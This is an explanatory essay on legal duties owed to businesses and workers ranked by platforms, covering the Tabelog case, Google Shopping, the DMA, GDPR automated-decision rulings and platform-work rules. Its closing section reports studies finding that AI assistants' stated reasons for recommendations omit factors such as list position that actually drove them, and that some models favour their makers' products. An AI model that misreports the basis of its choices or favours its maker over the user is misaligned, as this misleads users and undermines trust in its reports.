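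Hanryumura argued that nobody can objectively define what ordinary diners think. That is a fair objection, but Kakaku.com could have tested its formula by asking a sample of diners to compare chains with independent restaurants. According to the judgment, the company considered how large the adjustment should be, but how it did so is redacted in the public copy. The public copy also doesn't explain why family restaurants and fast-food outlets were exempt.

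Outsiders can't judge whether the High Court was right on this point. According to MLex's *Japan court decision on ranking algorithm pushes digital-platform ball forward*, only six of Kakaku.com's 1,220 employees knew the ranking system. Lawyers told MLex they knew of no earlier competition case in which a court had asked a company to disclose its algorithm. Without such a request, Hanryumura could hardly have argued about the formula.

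### Was the chain entitled to a warning?

The High Court also disagreed about notice. Tabelog had said publicly that it reviewed its formula regularly, so restaurants knew their scores could change. A specific warning would have given them time to work around the change. Kakaku.com identified chains mainly by checking whether an operator's official website listed the restaurant as one of its outlets, so a company with advance notice could have edited its website.

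The judges also worried that if Kakaku.com warned restaurants so that they could avoid losing points, diners might suspect it of helping restaurants protect their scores. The judges saw no link between the lack of a warning and the lost customers, since the scores would have fallen even with a warning.

These are better arguments against advance notice than against telling restaurants afterwards. Kakaku.com could have told its member restaurants in June 2019 that belonging to a chain now affected scores, without revealing the weights or how it identified chains. They would then have known why they had lost points and could have explained it to customers. The High Court accepted that telling diners about the purpose and content of a change might make them trust the scores more, but held that this did not create a duty to the restaurants.

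### How much business did the score cost?

The High Court also held that Hanryumura had not shown how its restaurants fared compared with independent ones that served similar food in the same areas. This comparison matters because sales can fall for reasons that affect all restaurants, such as bad weather or a pandemic. If the chain's bookings fell by 30% and those of its closest competitors by 20%, the new formula can't have caused all of the chain's loss.

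But the comparison can exaggerate the loss, since some customers who leave the chain go to those same competitors. Suppose the chain and one competitor each have 1,000 customers, and a weak economy would have left both with 900. The formula change then moves 100 customers from the chain to the competitor, leaving the chain with 800 and the competitor with 1,000. The gap is 200, twice the number of customers the chain lost because of the change. If those 100 customers had spread across 50 competitors, each would have gained only two, and the gap would have been close to the true loss.

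A platform could measure the effect of a lower rank or score more directly with a randomised test, but suppliers can't run one. Requiring suppliers to prove exactly how much business they lost therefore favours the platform, which holds the records, unless judges can order it to hand them over.

### The claim that the High Court left open

Hanryumura also argued that Tabelog resembled a credit-rating agency and should have to publish changes to its methods. The High Court rejected this argument because Tabelog bases its scores on diners' reviews rather than its own inspections. The court also held that restaurants have no right to stop Kakaku.com from changing its formula.

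However, the judges added that a restaurant may have a legally protected interest in the score on its page if such scores have a large and direct effect on where people eat. As an example of a violation, they described a site that conspires with one restaurant to lower a competitor's score. A site with an honest purpose could also violate the interest if it made a change that was not necessary and reasonable for that purpose and that caused a particular restaurant's score to fall significantly. This would apply even to a restaurant that had never joined the site.

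Hanryumura could not benefit from the passage, because it had sued over the change of formula, not the publication of the lower scores, and because the judges thought the change was reasonable. The passage still gives other restaurants a possible claim that does not depend on competition law, though they would face much the same difficulty with the secret formula.

Nordot reported that Hanryumura's president, Im Hwa Bin, called the ruling "regrettable", and the company appealed in February 2024. Four Supreme Court judges later unanimously dismissed the appeal, according to Particle.news' *Japan's Top Court Rejects Appeal in Tabelog Ratings Dispute, Confirming Platform's Win*.

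### Would liability freeze improvement?

Kakaku.com argued that if a lower score were enough to make a change unlawful, every change would be unlawful. When a site deletes fake reviews or corrects a bug, some businesses will lose customers.

Damages could be large enough to deter a platform from improving its formula. Hanryumura said that the change had affected more than 5,000 other chain restaurants. The District Court's award came to about ¥1.83 million per restaurant. At that rate, damages for 5,000 restaurants would have cost Kakaku.com about ¥9.1 billion. Suppose the company expected a new formula to earn it ¥500 million but saw a one in ten chance of having to pay ¥9.1 billion. Its expected liability would be ¥910 million, so it would do better to keep the old formula, however poor it was. Protecting the restaurants that the old formula overrates would then harm those it underrates.

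But the District Court objected to a large, unannounced disadvantage for which it found no adequate justification, not to a lower score alone. Under that standard, a site could easily justify removing fake reviews. It would need more evidence to justify marking down every chain except those that serve hamburgers or family meals. It would have no justification for lowering scores to make restaurants buy more advertising. Hanryumura alleged that this had happened, but the High Court did not accept the allegation.

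Liability of this kind would encourage companies to test a change and record their reasons before launching it. It would still discourage some good changes, because companies can't be sure a judge will accept their reasons. In the Tabelog case, for example, two courts reached opposite conclusions. A modest payment for failing to tell suppliers about an important new criterion would expose companies to less risk than full compensation for lost sales, and would encourage them to explain the change rather than avoid it.

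### When the platform competes with its suppliers

The argument about improvement is weaker when the company that produces the ranking also appears in it. In the early 1980s, travel agents in the United States booked flights on computer systems owned by airlines, such as American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo. Agents tended to book from the first screen, where the owners gave their own flights an advantage. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the airline regulator, barred these systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights and required them to apply the same criteria to every airline.

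An airline that owned a reservation system could still sort flights by departure time or journey length, even if that favoured its own flights. An airline with slow connections still came near the bottom, and the rules did not entitle it to more passengers. The Department of Transportation let the rules expire in 2004. By then, the big American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and travellers could compare flights online.

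In a similar case, *Google Shopping*, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google showed that service in an illustrated box near the top of its search results, while its algorithms demoted competing comparison sites. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results.

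The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024. Under the ruling, a dominant company that treats competitors worse than it treats itself breaks competition law only if it departs from "competition on the merits", meaning competition through better products or prices, in a way that could harm competition. Google's conduct met this test because comparison sites depended on its search traffic and could not effectively replace it, and because Google applied demotions to them that it did not apply to its own service.

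A Commission decision that a company broke the law binds national courts, so claimants had to prove only that the violation lost them money, and how much. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million, including interest, to the comparison site Idealo, and about €107 million to another company, Producto. Idealo had asked for at least €3.3 billion. Google said it would appeal.

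Idealo had a great advantage over Hanryumura because a regulator with the power to demand internal documents had already spent years establishing what Google did. The Berlin judges still had to estimate how much traffic Idealo would have had if Google had obeyed the law, but they did not have to decide how much traffic it deserved.

### A ban without proof of harm

The EU's Digital Markets Act makes such cases simpler because the European Commission does not have to show that a particular ranking harmed competition. The Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the Commission designates. Since March 2024, Article 6(5) has forbidden gatekeepers to rank their own products and services above similar ones from other companies, and has required them to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking.

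In March 2025 the Commission told Google that, in its preliminary view, Google Search still favoured the company's own services, including those for shopping and hotel bookings. A month later it issued the first fines under the Act, but these were against Apple and Meta for breaking other rules.

In November 2025 the Commission also began to investigate whether Google unfairly demotes news publishers whose websites carry material from commercial partners. Google says it demotes these sites to fight spam. The case resembles Tabelog's more than *Google Shopping*, because the publishers object to a rule about what they publish, and Google defends the rule as a way to keep its results trustworthy. If the duty to rank on "fair" conditions covers such rules, it could help suppliers who do not compete with the platform, though not a restaurant on a site too small to be a gatekeeper.

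South Korea's Supreme Court has been more reluctant to interfere. The country's competition regulator fined the search company Naver more than ₩26 billion for changing its shopping-search algorithm in ways that favoured sellers on Naver's own marketplace over sellers on rival ones. A lower court upheld the fine, but in October 2025 the Supreme Court sent the case back. It held that a company may generally design its search to suit its own business, and that the regulator had not adequately shown that Naver's changes were likely to restrict competition.

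The Korean and EU courts agree that a platform does not automatically abuse its dominance by favouring its own products. Their decisions differed mainly because of what the regulator managed to prove in each case. Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act removes the need to prove harm when the platform is a gatekeeper, but it also forbids some rankings that do no harm. If a gatekeeper's own product is the best, the company must be able to show that the product ranked first by the same criteria as everything else.

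### Amazon's default seller

Several sellers often offer the same item on Amazon, which lists their offers on one product page. An algorithm picks one offer for the "Buy Box", the part of the page with the buttons to add the item to a basket or buy it immediately. Customers can look for the other offers, but few do. In a lawsuit filed in September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that nearly 98% of Amazon's sales go through the Buy Box.

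Holding the Buy Box is therefore worth much more than a high place in an ordinary list. If 1,000 customers bought a kettle and one seller held the Buy Box throughout, that seller would make about 980 of the sales and the other sellers would share about 20. Amazon can divide the sales more evenly by rotating the Buy Box among sellers with similar offers, but it decides who is eligible.

The FTC and 17 states allege that when a seller offers a lower price on another website, Amazon may use this power to remove the seller's offer from the Buy Box or push it down the search results. A seller that could charge $27 on a website with lower fees may then charge $30 everywhere to avoid losing sales on Amazon. If so, customers pay more even when they shop elsewhere. The FTC also alleges that sellers in effect have to pay for Amazon's delivery service to qualify for Prime, Amazon's membership programme,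 and so reach many of its customers.

Amazon replies that it has no duty to highlight bad prices, and that customers would trust it less if it did. This is a reasonable defence of comparing prices, but it does not address the allegation that the practice keeps prices high on other sites. That allegation depends on evidence about what sellers do when they lose the Buy Box.

A federal judge in Seattle allowed most of the FTC's case against Amazon to proceed in 2024 and set the trial for February 2027. California brought a similar case in 2022. In the District of Columbia, a trial judge dismissed the attorney general's case in 2022, but an appeals court revived it in 2024. These are public enforcement cases, so even a complete victory for the FTC would not automatically compensate a seller who lost the Buy Box.

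The EU settled its own investigation in December 2022 without a fine. Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the Buy Box offer, and to show a second offer when it differed enough from the first in price or delivery. The second offer gives another seller a chance of a sale, but Amazon did not have to guarantee one.

### Rules that require an explanation

European suppliers can also rely on a procedural duty. The EU's platform-to-business regulation, adopted in 2019, requires platforms to describe the main criteria that determine ranking and explain why these matter more than others. Platforms must also disclose whether suppliers can pay for a better position and any advantages they give their own products. They do not have to publish their algorithms or anything that would help suppliers deceive customers.

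Suppose Tabelog operated in France and chain membership was one of its main criteria. It would probably have to say so in its terms, and normally give suppliers at least 15 days' notice before changing them. A restaurant could complain to the platform, or a trade association could go to court on its behalf. But to win damages, the restaurant would still have to show that it lost customers because the platform didn't disclose the rule. The High Court's reasoning about notice suggests that this would be hard, because the restaurant's score would have fallen even if Tabelog had disclosed it.

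In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, keeping a few provisions for a transitional period. It argued that newer laws, such as the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, had largely overtaken the regulation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree before the proposal becomes law.

The newer laws are only a partial replacement. Article 6(5) covers only gatekeepers, and the Digital Services Act's rules on recommendation algorithms exempt small companies and mainly serve the people who use the service to find things. A hotel that depends on a medium-sized booking site might lose its clearest right to know why it ranks where it does. Japan's disclosure statute is similarly limited to platforms that the government designates.

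### Competition, dependence or fair shares?

Competition law in the United States and the EU protects competition, so it helps individual suppliers mainly when their exclusion also harms the market. A large loss is not enough, even if the platform is dominant. If the food-delivery company's new formula sends the curry house's customers to a hundred other restaurants, diners still have plenty of choice and competition may be as strong as before. The curry house would have a better case if the company owned restaurants and ranked them first.

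Japan's rule on superior bargaining positions protects dependent suppliers more directly. It can apply even in a competitive market, as long as one business depends on another that it can't do without. Hanryumura proved that it was in this position and still lost. This fits the philosophical point that dependence makes a loss worse but doesn't show that anyone did wrong. The District Court and the High Court both required more than dependence, but they disagreed about how good a reason a platform needs before it imposes a loss on those who can't leave.

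The High Court applied a lenient test, asking whether Kakaku.com had suppressed Hanryumura's ability to make its own business decisions. It noted that the chain remained free to cook, serve and advertise as it liked. Few ranking changes would fail this test, because a supplier can nearly always do those things even after losing its customers. But the court's remarks about a protected interest in a published score suggest a stricter test, under which a platform would have to show that a change was necessary and reasonable.

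None of these laws guarantees a supplier a fair share of business. The airline rules, Article 6(5) and Amazon's promises to the EU prohibit discrimination, while the platform-to-business regulation mostly imposes procedural duties. Idealo was awarded €465 million because Google broke competition law, not because Idealo was entitled to keep a share of the market. If Google had ranked every comparison site by the same criteria and Idealo had still come last, Idealo would have had no claim under *Google Shopping*, however many customers it lost.

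## What is owed to people whose work or credit depends on a score?

Hanryumura had to bring a competition case before it could argue about Tabelog's formula. In the EU, a driver or loan applicant can ask for an explanation of a damaging score without suing. They have this right because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, protects information about individuals, not companies, and because labour law protects workers.

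There are good reasons for the difference. A score can be a judgement of someone's honesty or reliability, and a bad score can follow that person from one lender to the next. Katell's argument about self-respect applies to people but not to companies. Most workers also live on one income, whereas investors can spread their money across several businesses.

Still, the legal distinction is only a rough guide to who needs protection. If the owner of the curry house trades as an individual, information about the restaurant may also be personal data about the owner. If the owner runs it through a company, the company has no rights under the GDPR, though a fall in the ranking would cost the owner just as much.

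### When a computer may not decide alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and that have legal effects on a person or affect them "similarly significantly". The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online loan application as an example.

A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

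In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this rule and for telling drivers too little about it. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The French data regulator, which worked on the case, says in *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026) that no human took part in these decisions and that drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The closures therefore met all three conditions.

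Uber disputes this, saying that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's data regulators.

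Even if every customer rating had been fair, Uber would still have committed the violation, because it needed a human to decide unless one of the exceptions applied.

### "We only supply a number"

Uber itself used the ratings to close accounts. Often, though, one company calculates a score and another acts on it, so each can say the other is responsible. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau.

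SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay loans by comparing them with others with similar characteristics. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to list the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

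The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, rejects that defence. It holds that calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The judges also read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody complains, so SCHUFA needs one of the exceptions to produce such scores.

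The judges were worried about a gap in the law that could leave an applicant unable to get an explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but could say that it hadn't made the decision. The bank had made the decision but usually wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

The same reasoning could apply to any company that sells scores rating people. Suppose a firm rates tenants for landlords. If landlords reject 97 of every 100 applicants who score below 50, the firm has in effect decided who gets a flat, regardless of its contracts. It would make little difference if a letting agency employee signed each refusal but nearly always followed the score. But if landlords reject 55 of every 100 applicants below 50 and 45 of every 100 above it, the score is only one consideration among several.

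Real cases will often fall between these two, and the Court did not say how strongly a client must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. Mondaq, a legal-news site, calls this the main open question. The ruling also depended on a factual finding about how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The same score might therefore count as a decision when a bank uses it but not when a landlord does. This gives a company with many clients a reason not to find out how they use its scores.

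The SCHUFA ruling is harder to apply to a freelancer's star rating. It concerned a bank whose refusal mattered by itself, whereas a freelancer with a poor rating may lose their livelihood because hundreds of clients each choose somebody else, and no single choice has a significant effect. A court could extend the reasoning, since clients who pass over a freelancer can't explain the rating either. If the platform hides low-rated freelancers from its search results, a court doesn't need to extend the reasoning, because the platform has already acted on the score.

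### What an explanation has to contain

In another case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

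The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that a woman had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company had actually applied in scoring her. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her personal data the company had used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't follow either. A company can't refuse to explain a system because it is complicated. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

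Suppose a ride-hailing company closes the accounts of drivers who average below 4.6, Uber's old threshold, and a driver averages 4.58 over 500 trips. The driver has 2,290 stars and needed 2,300. The company could explain that ten more stars would have kept the account open. Most drivers would find that more useful than the code. But the driver still wouldn't know whether ten passengers each took off a star out of prejudice, or whether the company had a good reason to choose 4.6 instead of 4.5.

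The judgment also requires a company that wants to protect a trade secret to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. In the Tabelog case, the Tokyo High Court took the view that a defendant may decide how much of a secret formula to reveal. The GDPR approach is better because someone other than the company checks whether the secrecy is justified.

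### A courier's reliability and a driver's next ride

The food-delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its Italian riders by reliability and by how often they worked at busy times. Riders who missed a shift or cancelled late lost points. The best-ranked riders could book the following week's shifts from 11 a.m. on Mondays, while others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m. If the first group took 80 of 100 Saturday-night shifts, everyone else could book only the remaining 20.

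In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's ranking of riders was unlawful because it penalised those who had missed work through illness or a strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Deliveroo had applied the same rule to everyone, but the judge found that the rule discriminated indirectly. Deliveroo already made exceptions for accidents at work and for faults in its own app, so it could take account of reasons for absence when it wanted to. The court awarded €50,000 to the trade unions that had brought the case. Deliveroo had abandoned the ranking by then.

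In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola. Uber said employees had reviewed its accusations of fraud before it closed the drivers' accounts. The judges thought the employees' role was little more than symbolic, so they treated the closures as automated decisions. A reviewer who had to approve 400 closures in an eight-hour day, for example, would have 72 seconds for each.

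The court also ordered the companies to explain how they used drivers' data to allocate rides and set fares. In Ola's case this included drivers' earnings profiles and scores for the likelihood of fraud. These orders bring Article 22 much closer to ranking, because they cover how a platform divides work among people who still have their accounts. Restaurants on a delivery app would like to know how it allocates orders, but they usually have only the weaker right to a description of the main ranking criteria.

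### New rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, adds to these rights. Simet and Bacciarelli put the number of people who work through apps in the EU at about 43 million. Under the directive:

- Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and judge them.
- Only a human may decide to suspend workers or close their accounts.
- Workers can ask for the reasons for important decisions, have a human review them, and contest them.
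- Platforms may not use personal data to predict whether workers will join a union or go on strike.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before they change these systems.
- If a platform controls how people work, the law presumes that they are its employees unless the platform proves otherwise.

The rule on closing accounts is stricter than Article 22, because a platform can't avoid it by asking workers to consent to automation. The main rules on algorithms also protect self-employed workers, so a courier can ask why an account was closed without first proving they are an employee.

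Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. The Czech government has published a draft law and expects its key provisions to apply from January 2027, but eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the start of December.

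The delay matters because an EU directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. Until Germany passes a law, a courier in Berlin can't use the new rules against a platform and must rely on the GDPR and existing German labour law. The CJEU can fine countries that are late, as it did in 2025 when it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers, but couriers would receive nothing from such a fine.

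Article 22 may also change. The European Commission has proposed replacing the article's general ban with more permissive rules, a plan that AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, has criticised. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but they still have to settle a final text with the European Parliament.

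Outside the EU, the United Nations' International Labour Organization adopted its first treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193, on 12 June 2026. Delegates voted for it by 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to EPLO (2026), an international organisation that attended. EZA's *114th ILO Conference adopts Convention on platform work* (2026) explains that the convention applies to platform workers whatever their employment status. It also covers the use of algorithms to manage them, but it binds only countries that ratify it.

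### Mostly duties about process

Most of these rights govern how a company makes a decision, not what it decides.

| Right | Kind of duty | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| No serious decision by computer alone (Article 22) | Process | A decision by a human, who may reach the same result |
| Explanation of a score or decision (GDPR and the directive) | Process | Reasons, and a chance to find mistakes |
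| Human review and a chance to contest (GDPR and the directive) | Process | A corrected decision, if the reviewer agrees |
| Consultation before a system changes (the directive) | Process | A say for workers' representatives, but no veto |
| No penalty for illness or strikes (the Deliveroo ruling) | Non-discrimination | A ranking that ignores those absences |
| No use of data to predict strikes or union membership (the directive) | Non-discrimination | Protection from being singled out |
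| Minimum wage and sick pay, for those who count as employees | Partly outcome | A minimum income from the work the platform assigns |

The minimum wage comes closest to an outcome duty, because a platform must pay it even if its procedure for allocating work is perfectly fair. It could make a large difference to workers' pay. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, in which respondents earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage.

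Labour law can limit the harm a low rank does, but a minimum wage doesn't entitle anyone to a share of the work. If a courier near the bottom of a ranking gets 10 hours a week and one near the top gets 35, the platform can pay both the minimum wage and leave the ranking as it is.

### Do explanations change anything?

Critics can object that an explanation is of little use to someone who can't alter the result. The Austrian phone customer's experience supports them. She spent more than five years seeking an explanation for the refusal of a €10 phone contract, which few people would do. In October 2019 a court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough information. When she tried to enforce the ruling, the Vienna authorities said the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing more. She had to sue again, and the CJEU's judgment in 2025 only sent the case back to Vienna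 with instructions.

Drivers have had similar trouble. Two drivers had won the right to know why Uber closed their accounts, but Uber disputed how much it had to disclose. Six months after the Amsterdam appeal rulings, a Dutch court found that Uber had still not properly explained the closures and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

The French drivers achieved more by complaining together. In 2020 a human-rights group took complaints to the French regulator, eventually on behalf of 171 drivers, and Uber has since stopped the automated closures, which also helps drivers who never complained. But the decision took six years, and the 171 drivers don't automatically share in the fine, which comes to about €4.8 million for each of them. They would have to claim compensation separately.

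A review can help much sooner if the reviewer has the power to reopen an account, and speed matters because workers lose income while they wait. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all respondents, said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own reports, and they don't show whether an explanation helped anyone clear their name, but they suggest that many closures are mistakes that a competent person could correct.

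Explanations are less helpful when the company has correctly applied a bad rule, and they can even strengthen the rule's effect. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing might lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. A clear explanation of how refusals affect ratings would give them more reason to accept those rides, unless they could also change the rule or refuse without penalty.

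Reviewing individual cases usually fixes less in a ranking than in an account closure. A platform can reopen one driver's account with little effect on other drivers, but it can't move every courier into the group that books shifts first. If 200 couriers in Deliveroo's last booking group asked for a review, the reviewer could correct the records of those whose absences the company had counted wrongly. The rest would need the company to change how it allocates shifts. The Italian unions could challenge Deliveroo's ranking rule because it penalised riders for being ill or on strike. If the rule had ranked riders only by delivery speed, those in the last group might have received an excellent explanation and still had to book late.

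## Who answers when an AI assistant picks the supplier?

Deliveroo's riders at least knew that the company ranked them, because the ranking decided when they could book. A hotel has no such clue when a traveller asks an AI assistant where to stay and the assistant names somewhere else. It may never learn that anyone asked. About 40% of American travellers used generative AI to plan a trip in 2025, according to industry figures that Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) cite in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*

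An assistant can leave out far more than a ranked list does. In the earlier example, seller B came second, barely behind seller A, and still got 39% of the exposure. If an assistant names only its first choice, B gets none. Random variation between answers doesn't correct this either. When Baig and colleagues gave eleven models each of 108 choices five times, eight of the models never changed an answer.

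The assistant also writes its own description of a supplier, which may include claims that no customer or supplier made. More companies are involved, too. A developer trains the language model, a shopping or travel service builds an assistant on it, other companies supply the prices and reviews, and the user types a request. When a supplier complains, each of them can say that another is responsible.

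### How models weigh a hotel's reputation

Baig and colleagues tested twelve models, from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5. In each of 3,024 main trials, a model read about five invented four-star hotels and recommended one to a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability. The researchers randomised each hotel's rating, number of reviews, price, place in the list and age of latest review. They also randomised whether its managers replied to reviews, whether it belonged to a chain and whether it had an environmental certificate.

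A rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of a recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0. The certificate added 11.6 points, although research on human guests usually finds that it matters much less than price or rating. Replies from managers made no measurable difference. Having 2,100 reviews instead of 45 added 8.3 points, so a new hotel starts at a disadvantage with assistants, much as it does on review sites.

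The hotel listed first did about 2.9 points better than the average of the other four. Since charging $120 more set a hotel back 30 points, or a quarter of a point per dollar, being listed first was worth about $11.70 a night. Most models were close to neutral about list position, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points, nearly as large an effect as having the top rating.

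Each model also gave a reason for its choice. The features that appeared most often in a model's reasons tended to be the ones that influenced it most, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85 (1 would mean the two orders matched exactly). But list position, which had more influence overall than chain membership, appeared in at most 0.7% of any model's reasons. Brand appeared in 55% of one model's reasons, though it hardly affected the choices of the panel as a whole. The EU's Court of Justice requires firms that score people's credit to explain the procedure they actually applied, and reasons like these are a poor substitute for that explanation.

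The audit covers only the last step of a recommendation. A real assistant first has to find hotels, and it can't recommend one it never finds, however good that hotel's rating. Two of the three researchers also have ties to Fandaqah, a hospitality company that supplied the computing.

### Do shopping agents agree with one another?

Some assistants go further and buy the product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose one. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings and labels.

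All three models chose more often from the top row, but GPT-4.1 chose more often from the left-hand column, Claude from the middle two and Gemini from the two on the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the top middle made Claude about five times as likely to choose it. An instruction to ignore position made little difference. The table shows the effects on a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

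| Change to the product's listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The shop's operator awards the "Overall Pick" label, so a marketplace that gave it to its own products could very effectively steer these agents towards them without any advertising.

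Newer models choose differently from one another and from their predecessors. In later tests with the same imitation shop, one Fitbit watch's share of purchases rose from about 45% with Claude Sonnet 4 to about 77% with Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 25% with GPT-4.1 to 6% with GPT-5.1, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*. A supplier could gain or lose most of its sales through an assistant when a company it has never dealt with updates the model.

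*Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose between software tools. Given two neutral descriptions, GPT-5.4 mini favoured the first by as much as 94 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second by 59. These effects are much larger than those for most models in the hotel audit, probably because neutral descriptions give a model little else to base a choice on. Consistent with this, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price with models that responded strongly to price, but more than 80% with two that largely ignored it. If so, position would matter most between suppliers who are almost equally good, such as A and B.

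Many of these models are small or out of date, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the assistants people use at the end of 2026. The evidence that preferences vary between models is stronger than the evidence that any particular preference will last.

### Remembering who exaggerated

Suppliers can also tailor their product descriptions to AI assistants. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, another AI model rewrote one product's description without inventing features. The new description significantly increased the product's share of purchases in a quarter of cases, once by 23.6 percentage points.

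*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated platforms competing for an AI assistant's recommendation. The assistant passed a customer's request to six platforms, each of which offered one product and explained why it was suitable. The assistant ranked the best three, and the simulated customer bought one or none. Two platforms were strict about evidence and drawbacks, two were balanced, and two exaggerated. The exaggerators wrote confidently and played down drawbacks, but they couldn't invent features. They supplied a third of the products and took 73–78% of the first places, depending on the product type.

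The researchers then let the assistant keep a record. After each purchase, a model compared the platform's explanation with the customer's simulated review and noted how reliable the explanation had been. The exaggerators' share of first places fell to 36–41%, not far above their share of the supply. Customers also became, on average, 5.8 percentage points more likely to buy the product that a real customer with the same history had bought and rated highly.

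The record penalised platforms for misleading claims, not for disappointing products. One platform recommended a guitar speaker but warned that it was made for bass. The customer returned it because it lacked bite, but the platform still got a high reliability mark because its warning had been correct.

Language models filled every role in this market, including the customers. When the researchers repeated the test on sports goods with four different models making the judgements, the exaggerators' share started between 45.7% and 78.1% and ended between 22.0% and 48.7%. The record reduced their share every time, but by varying amounts.

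Records also take time to build. In the first 50 rounds, exaggerators still took 56.7% of first places when each customer's assistant kept its own record, compared with 39.3% when all the assistants shared one. Someone who buys a guitar speaker once in ten years will never build a useful record alone. Assistants would have to pool their records, and whoever ran the pool would be running a new reputation system, with the familiar problem of how to treat newcomers with no history.

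### Whom does the assistant work for?

A duty of loyalty requires someone to act for another person's benefit instead of their own or a third party's. An estate agent helping a buyer can't secretly take a seller's money to recommend a house. Someone who asks an assistant to find a hotel relies on it in much the same way. The software itself can't owe a duty, so the company that offers the assistant plausibly owes that person loyalty.

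Sometimes it is obvious whom an agent represents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, each volunteer had a separate Claude agent, which traded goods with the other volunteers' agents on the terms its volunteer had set. Customers also expect a shop's chatbot to sell the shop's stock. It is harder to tell when an assistant looks independent but earns money from suppliers or favours its maker. The technology publication Latent Space asked leading models to recommend products and found that they tended to favour their own makers' coding tools, though GPT models sometimes recommended Claude. This could have happened without anyone at the companies intending it.

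Loyalty also means applying the user's priorities. The models in the hotel audit did this in part. They treated the environmental certificate as worth $65.40 a night to the couple who cared about sustainability and $36.80 to the family on a budget. But the family never mentioned the environment, and $36.80 a night is a lot for people watching their spending.

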